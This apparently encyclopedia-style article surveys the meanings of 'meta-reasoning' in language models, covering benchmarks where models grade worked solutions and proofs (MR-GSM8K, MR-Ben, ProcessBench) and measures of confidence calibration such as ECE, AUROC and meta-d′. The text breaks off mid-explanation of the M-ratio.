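# Meta-reasoning in language models: what it is and how it is tested

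## Where the word comes from and why it has several meanings

Meta-reasoning means reasoning about reasoning. For example, someone working out a sum might wonder whether the answer is right, or whether to spend another five minutes on it. Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have used the word for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They now use it for at least five different abilities, and a model that is good at one is not necessarily good at the others.

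A small problem shows how much the five meanings differ. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The first answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Psychologists have given people this puzzle for years, and Ball and Richardson (2025) report in *Metareasoning* that most get it wrong.

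Suppose a pupil has written three steps: the total is 110 cents, the bat costs 100 cents, so the ball costs 10 cents. Some researchers would ask a model to grade this solution. The model should reply that the solution is wrong, that the first error is in the second step, and that the pupil mistook the difference between the two prices for the price of the bat.

Other researchers study how a model assesses its own work. The model solves the puzzle itself, estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and may recheck its working if the estimate is low.

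Meta-reasoning can also mean rewriting a question to remove details that don't affect the answer. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. If A is the price of the bat and B is the price of the ball, the question becomes A + B = 110 and A = B + 100, so B = 5.

A model also has to decide whether several lines of algebra are worth the extra time and computing power, since answering immediately takes almost none but risks the ten-cent mistake. It may also have to choose a method before it starts, such as writing equations or guessing a price and checking it.

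### Tokens, chains of thought and effort

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. At first, users got one by asking for it, for example by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers trained it to do so, usually by rewarding correct final answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One benchmark often used in this field is GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems similar to the bat-and-ball problem.

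Experimenters can measure a person's effort by timing it, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is the amount of text it generates. The model runs its whole network once for each new token, so a longer chain of thought requires more computation, takes longer and costs more money. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) treat each token of the chain as one computation and use a cost term proportional to the number of tokens. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, averaged 45.8% across tasks when it had to answer at once and 56.4% when it first wrote a chain of thought, which used about 254 tokens per question.

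Token counts are still a rough measure, because a large model uses more compute per token than a small one, and a long chain of thought can be mostly padding.

### The two-level scheme

Much of the research on self-monitoring, in people and in machines, borrows a scheme from Nelson and Narens (1990). *Metamemory* examined how people manage their own memories, for example when revising for an exam. It split thinking into an object level, which carries out a task, and a meta level, which monitors and directs the object level. The terms came from the mathematician David Hilbert, who spoke of metamathematics, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spoke of metalanguage, a language for talking about another language.

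Monitoring carries information about the state of the object level up to the meta level. Control goes back down, letting the meta level start, continue, change or stop an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, the object level subtracts and gets ten cents. Doubting that answer is monitoring, and going back to check it is control.

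By design, the meta level keeps a running model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens give two department chairmen discussing their departments as an example of a pair in which neither is above the other.

Control is like speaking into a telephone in that it returns no information from the other end, so it depends on monitoring. But monitoring can mislead, and people can fail to act on it. In one experiment, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. They recalled 49%. This score doesn't show whether they misjudged their memories or stopped despite their doubts, which is why it is useful to distinguish monitoring from control.

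Nelson and Narens were also cautious about what people say of their own minds. They proposed studying introspection the way an optics specialist studies a telescope, to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts, rather than trusting it as early astronomers trusted their telescopes. It seems sensible to treat a language model's statement that it is 90% sure the same way.

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a systematic review of AI systems built to monitor themselves, found that 54.1% of them use Nelson and Narens's two levels. Nearly a fifth have no separate meta level and process thoughts about thoughts with the same machinery as everything else. A plain language model checking its own answer looks more like these single-level systems, since one network writes both the answer and the check.

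Researchers get round this by dividing up the model's behaviour rather than its components. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the object level is the model's attempts to solve a problem, and the meta level is its self-assessments plus a learned rule for acting on them. The paper presents this as a practical translation of the scheme, not a literal model of human memory. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has models answer questions and then decide whether to volunteer or withhold each answer, a procedure taken from experiments on people. It uses the scheme to distinguish three kinds of system: one that registers its errors but carries on regardless, one that applies the same policy to right and wrong answers, and one whose behaviour follows its monitoring.

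### Two older traditions

Artificial intelligence researchers came to the idea mostly by working on how to control a program's reasoning. IEAI's *Thinking about Thinking*, a history from an institute at the Technical University of Munich, traces its arrival in the field to the expert systems of the 1970s, which were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Their builders found that they needed another layer of knowledge to control how the rules were used.

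Later work addressed how a machine should use limited time. In *Metareasoning*, the introduction to a 2011 collection, Cox and Raja describe a planning program that always has a best plan so far and can always try to improve it. Because time passes while it plans, the program must keep deciding whether another round of planning is worth the delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had set out the theory of this choice by 1991. In this tradition, meta-reasoning mainly means choosing which computations to perform.

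Researchers also worked on monitoring, though Cox and Raja call it the less studied side. Their example is Meta-AQUA, a program that explained odd events in stories and recorded how it reached each explanation. When an explanation failed, the program searched the record for the cause and set goals for what to learn next.

Psychologists began by studying how people monitor their own memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) begins its history with Josef Hart, who showed in 1965 that people who cannot recall something still have a fairly reliable feeling of whether they know it. John Flavell coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the following decade, by analogy with "metalanguage". Nelson and Narens then proposed the two-level model, and Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the approach from memory to reasoning and problem solving.

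Researchers in the two traditions can draw the same diagram but use it to study different questions. AI researchers in the line of Russell and Wefald ask what a machine should compute next, while psychologists ask how people actually regulate their thinking. People rely largely on feelings of certainty, which can be strong even when the answer is wrong, as with the answer "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

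The terminology was unclear even before language models. Cox and Raja say "metareasoning" is an overloaded term with no consensus definition, and they quote the psychologist Ann Brown, who in 1987 called research on metacognition a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage."

### The word reaches language models

In 2023 the word "meta-reasoning" gained several new uses within nine months. In April, *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) used it for combining several lines of reasoning. A common method at the time was to have a model answer a question several times, each time with a fresh chain of thought, and take the majority answer. Yoran and colleagues instead gave the chains to another language model, the meta-reasoner, which picked out the useful facts and wrote a new answer. One question was whether Brad Peyton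 needed to know about seismology, and the majority answer, no, was wrong. One chain stated that seismology is the study of earthquakes, and others included facts about Peyton, a film director, and the film *San Andreas*. The meta-reasoner combined these facts and answered correctly. Across seven sets of questions, the method beat majority voting over the same number of chains by between 0.6 and 5.7 points. This use fits none of the five meanings neatly, because the model reads written reasoning as a grader would but produces an answer instead of a mark.

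In June 2023, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the word in *Meta-Reasoning* for something entirely different, a way of reducing word problems to symbols. Whether a boy eats three apples or throws them, the arithmetic is subtraction, and they wanted models to recognize the subtraction and ignore the details of the story. They call this a paradigm "defined in this work."

Then in December, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, had the model grade solutions instead of solving problems itself. They too present the usage as their own: "a concept we term 'meta-reasoning' in this paper."

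Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues seem to have each formed the word independently from "meta" and "reasoning". Neither paper cites Nelson and Narens, Russell and Wefald, Ackerman and Thompson, or Yoran and colleagues, and neither cites the other. The prefix can also be understood in more than one way. Zeng and colleagues use "meta" to mean "about", as in the older traditions. Wang and colleagues write of "meta-questions" and "meta-forms", where it means something closer to "general" and refers to the pattern that many differently worded problems share.

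Researchers returned to the older traditions in 2024. In *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) drew on how people adjust their strategies, and had a model choose from a pool of reasoning methods before solving a problem. They also cite the grading work of Zeng and colleagues, as if both belonged to one subject. De Sabbata and colleagues drew on Russell and Wefald, and trained models to write a chain of thought only when it was likely to be worthwhile. They define their term as "reasoning about reasoning", the same words Zeng and colleagues use to define grading. The definition is accurate for both uses but doesn't distinguish between them.

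*Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) adds planning to the term's meanings. It defines meta-level reasoning as producing a plan for answering a question in several steps, and object-level reasoning as carrying out those steps. The models did reasonably well at planning but often failed at the execution. The two levels are familiar, but the meta level here involves planning the work in advance, not monitoring it.

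### What the 2026 survey found

The related word "metacognition" is no clearer. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, traces the word's spread in language-model research to 2023 and concludes that it has no clear or agreed definition in the field. The survey finds that the word often means just that a model reviews and revises its output, which is only loosely related to what psychologists mean by it.

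The definitions that Liu and colleagues collect in their survey differ in substance. Li and colleagues require a model to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, which nobody can check from the model's text alone. Fleig-Goldstein's definition is based on behaviour. It requires the model to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task changes, in a situation where keeping the old strategy would have lowered that performance. The survey also lists the grading task of Zeng and colleagues among the methods with a loose or simplified connection to the concept. Liu and colleagues cover all of these uses without choosing between them.

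That is a reasonable choice for a survey, but it makes the results hard to combine. Liu and colleagues report that language models show reflective behaviour reminiscent of metacognition in some studies, but that their confidence judgements are far from effective in others. Some of this disagreement is probably about what models can do, but some surely comes from the word's different meanings, since a model can improve a draft by revising it and still fail to identify which of its answers are wrong.

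The same caution applies to the five meanings of meta-reasoning, which ask for different judgements about different things:

| Meaning | What the model judges | Whose reasoning it is | What the output is | A typical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a written solution | Whether each step of a solution holds | Another solver's | A verdict, the first error step and the reason for the error | Zeng and colleagues compare the model's marks with those of human annotators |
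| Monitoring one's own reasoning | How likely its own answer is to be right | The model's own, during or after the attempt | A level of confidence, or a decision to volunteer or withhold the answer | *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* checks whether those decisions track accuracy |
| Reducing a problem to its symbols | Which words matter to the answer | Nobody's yet; the object is the problem | The same problem in letters and arithmetic signs | Wang and colleagues compare accuracy with and without the rewriting |
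| Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost | Whether further thinking would improve the answer enough to pay for itself | The model's own, still to come | A decision to think on or to answer, visible in the length of the chain of thought | De Sabbata and colleagues set accuracy against tokens generated |
| Choosing a method before solving | Which method suits the problem | The model's own, before it starts | The name of a method, or a plan | Gao and colleagues compare choosing a method for each problem with using one method throughout |

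## Meta-reasoning as grading a written solution

Grading is probably the easiest of the five meanings to test, because people can mark the same solutions and compare their marks with the model's. Zeng and colleagues turned to it because they distrusted the usual test of mathematical ability, which counts correct final answers. By the end of 2023, several models could solve more than 80% of the problems in GSM8K, so the benchmark no longer distinguished them well. Some of that success may also have come from memorization, since the problems and answers are public and could have been in the models' training text. Some models with top GSM8K scores did surprisingly badly on a newly released Hungarian school exam.

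Zeng and colleagues point out that a right answer can also come from bad reasoning. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a pupil who got ten cents for the ball and then halved it for no good reason would reach the correct five cents. A test scored only on the answer would give that pupil full marks.

One way to make memorised answers less useful is to have the model grade a worked solution, as a teacher would. A model that has memorised the answer can reject any solution that ends in a different number, but it still has to find where the reasoning failed.

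### Building MR-GSM8K

The MR-GSM8K benchmark has 2,999 pairs of questions and solutions, and all the questions come from GSM8K. In 1,418 pairs, the question is unchanged. For example, one question asks how much change someone gets after buying five phones at $700 each with $4,000 in bills. Another 222 questions ask for a short program that computes the answer. The remaining 1,359 are reversed, so the phone question gives the change as $500 and asks how much the buyer handed over.

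Zeng and colleagues generated all the solutions with MetaMath-7B, a small model trained for school mathematics. They set it to vary its output and aimed for about half of the solutions to be right. Of the solutions, 1,428 were right and 1,571 were wrong.

Any solution with a wrong final answer counted as wrong. When the final answer was right, human annotators read the whole solution to see whether the reasoning supported it. For each wrong solution, they recorded the first error step, meaning the first step after which the correct answer could no longer be reached, and the reason for the error. Redundant steps didn't count as errors. In one question, Chester eats three eggs a day for 30 days, then five a day for another 30, and the task is to find how many dozen eggs he eats in total. MetaMath-7B's program began by setting the number of months of eating three eggs a day to two. The annotators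 marked step 1 as the error because that part lasts only 30 days.

Two annotators labelled each pair, and a supervisor settled disagreements. Half of the pairs then went through a second check, and the researchers inspected about a tenth. On average, a solution has 8.3 steps, and the first error comes at about the fourth.

### From marks to a score

About half of the solutions are right, so a model could get nearly half of its verdicts right by calling everything correct. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues score the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no labels agree:

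MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the model accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing and −1 for total disagreement.

For example, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, accepted 69.5% of the correct solutions and rejected 91.8% of the wrong ones. That makes TP about 992, FN 436, TN 1,442 and FP 129. The numerator is then about 1.37 million and the denominator about 2.17 million, which gives an MCC of 0.63.

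A model that calls every solution correct has a TP of 1,428, an FP of 1,571, and a TN and FN of zero. Both products in the numerator are therefore zero. The denominator is also zero, and by convention the coefficient is then set to 0. The model's plain accuracy would be 47.6%.

Two further measures cover the wrong solutions only. Step accuracy is the share of wrong solutions for which the model finds the first error step. Reason accuracy is the share for which it finds the step and also explains the error properly. The MR-Score combines all three:

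MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × step accuracy + w₃ × reason accuracy

An early version of the paper by Zeng and colleagues gives the weights as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so that the hardest task counts most. The final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, doesn't print the weights, but its scores fit the same numbers. For GPT-4-Turbo the three parts are 63.3, 48.8 and 46.3 out of 100:

0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 12.66 + 14.64 + 23.15 = 50.45

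The published score is 50.5. A model that accepts every solution gets zero on all three parts, since it never finds an error to locate or explain.

According to the final version, the weights came from a search for the combination that spread the models furthest apart. The wide gaps between models are therefore partly due to the scoring, though the models rank in much the same order on each part of the score.

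### Results on MR-GSM8K

These are some results from the final version, for models that saw no worked examples of grading. All figures are out of 100.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | MCC | Step accuracy | Reason accuracy | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.3 | 96.8 | 86.6 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.3 | 95.6 | 89.0 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
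| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 51.3 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3 | 93.8 | 16.2 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 | 98.3 | 5.1 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| Deepseek-Math-7B-RL | 77.3 | 52.3 | 30.4 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| WizardMath-7B | 99.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MetaMath-70B | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

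The two leaders, o1-preview and o1-mini, were OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024. Zeng and colleagues see the models' lead of about 20 points as evidence that grading needs slow, deliberate thinking. But the o1 models were also better at mathematics in general, which could also explain the lead, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

Even GPT-4-Turbo made elementary mistakes. It marked as correct a solution that multiplied $72 by 11/8 and got $90 instead of $99. It also rejected a sound solution because it treated 112 − 3x = 85 and 112 − 85 = 3x as different equations.

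MetaMath-70B solves 82.3% of GSM8K problems, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's 80.8%, yet it scores zero when grading solutions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that narrow training on mathematics problems produces only a superficial mastery of the reasoning.

### What a score of zero means

MetaMath-70B mostly failed to give a judgement at all, so it's not clear that it is bad at judging solutions. A model that guesses at random and accepts 60% of solutions will accept about 60% of the correct ones and reject about 40% of the wrong ones. Whatever share it accepts, the first two columns of the table should add up to roughly 100. For MetaMath-70B they add up to 8, so most of its replies can't have contained a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues report that MetaMath-70B and WizardMath seemed overfitted to the GSM8K answer format and couldn't follow the grading instructions.

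Deepseek-Math-7B-RL shows the same problem more clearly. It scored 11.6 with only the instructions. When the prompt also included three worked examples of grading, the model went back to solving the problems and its score fell to 0.1, though the longer prompt surely didn't remove its ability to judge a solution.

Format doesn't fully explain the low scores. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 plant errors in correct solutions and write an analysis of each, and they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on about 9,000 examples graded in this way. The trained model did give verdicts, but they were little better than guesses. It accepted 32% of the correct solutions and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, for an MR-Score of 10.5. So a very low score can reflect poor judgement, a failure to follow instructions, or both, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

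Worked examples could also bias a model that did follow the format. Two of the three examples showed correct solutions and one showed a wrong solution, and most models accepted solutions more often after seeing them. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rejected 52% of the wrong solutions without the examples and 8% with them.

The MR-Score also penalizes models much less for rejecting too many solutions than for accepting too many. Four-fifths of the weight depends only on the wrong solutions, so a model that rejects nearly everything can still earn points for the errors it locates. Llama3-8B rejected almost 97% of the correct solutions and still scored 17.2.

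Another limit is that all the solutions came from MetaMath-7B. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that other models and people make different kinds of mistakes. Because the models were grading another model's solutions, a high MR-Score doesn't show that a model can monitor its own reasoning, and models often fail to correct their own errors.

### MR-Ben

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up benchmark, dealt with some of these limits. It extended grading to 5,975 question-solution pairs in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and programming. The questions range from high-school to professional level, and the solutions came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium. Only 40% of the solutions are correct, and only 16% of those in mathematics. Annotators marked and explained the first error, and also wrote a correction.

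The scoring again combines MCC, step accuracy and reason accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's explanation of an error with the human one, and its decisions matched the researchers' own in 92 of 100 sampled cases. The average scores over the seven subjects were 58.9 for o1-preview, 51.0 for o1-mini, 45.8 for GPT-4o, 43.2 for GPT-4-Turbo, 19.2 for Llama3-70B and 4.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even o1-preview performed unevenly, scoring 69.8 in mathematics but 46.1 in logic.

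The standard prompt asked the model to analyze the solution before giving a verdict. When Zeng and colleagues removed that instruction, the MR-Scores fell to nearly zero. Models seem to need a chain of thought to grade solutions, much as they do to solve problems.

Another experiment tested whether models miss errors because they can't locate them or because they don't recognize that the solution is wrong. The researchers took 100 wrong solutions from each subject and told the models that each one was wrong. Llama3-70B then found the first wrong step in 34.6% of cases, up from 14.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate barely changed, from 40.9% to 41.6%. Llama3-70B could apparently find many errors that it normally missed, while GPT-4-Turbo's misses seem to have had some other cause.

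The direction of bias also changed between the two benchmarks. On MR-GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo was too harsh, rejecting 30% of correct solutions but accepting only 8% of wrong ones. On MR-Ben, Zeng and colleagues examined 21 of GPT-4's failures and found that it had accepted a flawed solution in every one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a grader's leniency depends on the material as well as the model.

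### Harder mathematics: ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Two benchmarks from 2025, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, require a model to locate the first error but not to explain it. ProcessBench covers four levels of mathematics, from GSM8K up to olympiad problems. Hard2Verify uses problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for university students. People marked the first errors in both.

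Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, describe how the scoring works. The model returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. One measure is the share of correct solutions that it accepts in full, and the other is the share of wrong solutions in which it finds the right step. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

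F1 = 2 × accepted × located / (accepted + located)

This mean is low whenever either part is low. A model that accepts every solution scores zero, as it does on the MR-Score, but so does a model that rejects every solution. Llama3-8B, which rejected nearly all solutions, would have scored very low on this measure.

Grading performance depends heavily on how difficult the mathematics is. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.3 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 43.6 on its hardest part, and 8.4 on Hard2Verify, where it accepted 88.1% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.4% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller but newer model, scored 22.4 on Hard2Verify when it could think at length before answering. It accepted 94.0% of the correct solutions and located 12.8% of the errors. Both models were far too lenient, so their approval of a solution to a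 hard problem is almost no evidence that the solution is right.

### Can researchers make a grader stricter?

Zhou and colleagues use "strictness" to mean a grader's tendency to accept or reject, and they looked for its source inside the model. When Qwen3-8B checks a solution, it usually writes one paragraph about each step. Many of these paragraphs were superficial, and where the model wrongly accepted a step, it often restated the faulty calculation without redoing it. The researchers therefore suspected that the verdict on a step was set before the model wrote the paragraph about it.

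To test this, they collected wrong solutions that Qwen3-8B accepted in some of 16 attempts and rejected in others. They recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, at the line break just before the paragraph on the faulty step. They then subtracted the average state for acceptances from the average for rejections, which gave a direction in the network's internal space that points from leniency towards strictness.

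Adding this direction to the hidden states while the model graded new solutions made it stricter. On the second-easiest part of ProcessBench, the best setting cut the number of flawed solutions it accepted by a third. A similar direction for leniency cut the number of correct solutions it rejected by 56.5%. The model's written reasoning also changed. It had accepted a solution in which a pupil simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, but after the adjustment it redid the sum and got the correct x + 59.

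Making the model stricter on every solution also made it reject more correct ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to estimate from the model's hidden states whether a solution was likely to be right, and used the estimate to decide whether the model should grade strictly or leniently. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3, slightly above the 71.6 of the larger Qwen3-14B. FARE-20B, a model trained for grading, gained more, going from 41.5 to 51.1 on Hard2Verify.

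Majority voting over several attempts helped less. With eight votes, Qwen3-8B's rate of locating errors on Hard2Verify rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Such a small gain would be expected if the mistakes come from a consistent bias towards accepting solutions, because voting removes random errors but not a bias shared across attempts.

### Checking proofs

Grading a proof requires reading the argument, because there is no final number to compare with an answer key. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how well language models grade proofs. They used three collections of model-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs, and where they had marked them out of seven, only a full seven counted as correct. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs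 accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a model that accepts everything gets 50%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average result, 87.7%, and the much smaller open model Qwen3.5-35B had the worst, 76.6%. The other leading model in the test was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The study dates from April 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the best graders probably do better now.

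The small models were closer to the leading models in accuracy than their size would suggest, but their verdicts were less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked each model to judge the same proof three times, and the small models were up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict every time. Most of the gap in accuracy came from the small models accepting flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. Both groups rejected good proofs at almost the same rate.

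The graders typically missed errors in two ways. Sometimes a grader repeated the flawed argument and approved it, much as Qwen3-8B did with school algebra. At other times it identified a gap, supplied the missing argument itself, and gave the proof credit for it.

Even the strongest models were sensitive to the wording of the instructions. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points. Under that prompt, most models accepted hardly any flawed proofs but also rejected many good ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that checking one step at a time can cause a model to miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

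They then asked whether small models lack the mathematics to find the errors or just don't look for them properly. Using an AI coding agent, they searched for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found nearly all of the errors across a set of 12 prompts, and 108 with the strictest single prompt. One prompt made use of the habit of filling gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The exact counts are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand.

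A grader must also accept good proofs, and these prompts rejected too many of them. In a second search, Naik and colleagues found a panel of 12 verdicts from eight prompts, which accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable. On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from about 76% to 85%, close to the leading models. Much of the small models' weakness therefore seems to come from how they check proofs. However, the panel needs 12 runs per proof, which reduces the saving from using a small model.

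### Errors that surface late

Finding the first error step is harder when the mistake looks harmless. In the pupil's solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle, a hurried grader might misread "a dollar more" as "a dollar" and accept the step that sets the bat's price at 100 cents. The error becomes noticeable only at the end, when the bat turns out to cost 90 cents more than the ball. The grader might then blame the last step, although its subtraction is correct.

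Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a method called PRO to address this problem in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. An ordinary step-by-step check tests whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. PRO also tests whether the next step follows from the current one. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, PRO breaks that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again. If the inconsistency remains, PRO lists the steps that might have caused it, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. It then selects the most likely source.

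PRO's benefit grew with the length of the reasoning. In an arithmetic task with adjustable depth, PRO scored 98.4% at the shallowest level, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary step-by-step method, but at the deepest level it led by 56.5% to 46.6%. On 400 GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in 76.8% of the wrong solutions with PRO, 71.0% with the step-by-step method, and 65.7% when it read the whole solution in one pass. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains with some other models, and PRO only matched the single pass at locating errors when they used DeepSeek-V3.2.

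Medical reasoning was much harder, and gains in locating errors often came with more rejections of sound reasoning. The test used 450 pieces of medical reasoning, some with planted errors. With PRO, Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0% of the errors, up from 17.8% in a single pass, but it accepted only 71.1% of the sound reasoning, down from 98.7%. The harmonic mean of the two rates still rose from about 30 to 51, a net improvement. For DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO instead raised acceptance of sound reasoning, from only a third in a single pass to 48.9%, while the share of errors it located fell slightly, from 44.9% to 42.2%.

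## Meta-reasoning as monitoring one's own reasoning

When a model monitors its own reasoning, it judges work it is about to do, is doing, or has just finished. Ackerman and Thompson, who study such judgements in people, define meta-reasoning as keeping track of how one's reasoning is going and deciding how much time and effort to give it. They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which constantly measures the temperature and can turn the furnace on or off.

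In their account, someone who reads the bat-and-ball puzzle first makes a judgement of solvability, an impression of whether the problem has a solution and whether they can find it. The first answer that comes to mind, ten cents, brings a strong or weak feeling of rightness. If the person keeps working, they have an intermediate confidence in each answer they consider, and may get a feeling of error. Once they settle on an answer, they have a final confidence that it is right.

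Experimenters study the feeling of rightness by asking people for a quick answer, having them rate how right it feels, and then letting them reconsider. People with a strong feeling of rightness spend little time rethinking and rarely change their answer. People also settle for answers they are less confident in as they spend longer on a problem. In some experiments, they gave answers in which they had only 20% confidence, even though they could have replied "I don't know".

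These feelings can mislead because people infer them from cues, such as ease. In experiments, people accepted a proposed solution more often when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct. People also expect the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but HIWEN is harder. Familiar subject matter raises confidence too, even when background knowledge interferes with logical reasoning. Some cues are useful, though. People feel less sure of their answers to problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind, and those problems are harder.

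### What carries over to a language model

As in studies of people, a researcher can ask a model for its confidence before, during or after a task and compare the reply with the result. But people's feelings of certainty mostly arise unprompted, whereas a model usually states its confidence because it is prompted to. That statement is just more generated text, and it doesn't show that an internal process is monitoring and adjusting the model's reasoning. Some researchers look for a confidence signal in the network itself, or train models to predict their own accuracy.

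Speed, the best-studied cue in people, has no exact counterpart in language models. A model that replies with a single token does about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. The nearest equivalent is likely the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses this probability as a measure of confidence and describes it as a measure of fluency.

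### Sensitivity and calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, getting six right with 90% confidence in each and four wrong with 80% confidence in each. Its sensitivity is perfect, because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. A user who accepted only the answers at 90% would accept no wrong answers. But its calibration is poor, because its average confidence is 86% and only 60% of its answers are right.

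The opposite can also happen. Cacioli describes a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

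ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. In the ten-question example, the gap is 10 points for the answers at 90% and 80 points for those at 80%, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and perfect sensitivity gives 1. The ten questions make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. If one of the wrong answers had a confidence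 of 95%, higher than all six right answers, the AUROC would be 18/24, or 0.75.

### Removing the effect of skill

The AUROC partly reflects skill at the task. For example, two people might listen for a faint tone on each trial and report whether they heard one. The person with better hearing finds most trials obvious and makes mistakes mainly on the faintest tones, where they also feel unsure. The other person is unsure on nearly every trial. The first person's confidence will separate right from wrong answers better, even if both are equally good at judging how sure to be, given what they heard.

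Signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods from research on perception, offers a correction. It starts with a measure of skill called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the listener reports a tone when one is played, and F is how often they report one when none is played. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For a listener with an H of 84% and an F of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

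Meta-d′ puts the listener's confidence ratings on the same scale. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence made full use of the evidence, would need in order to produce those ratings. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

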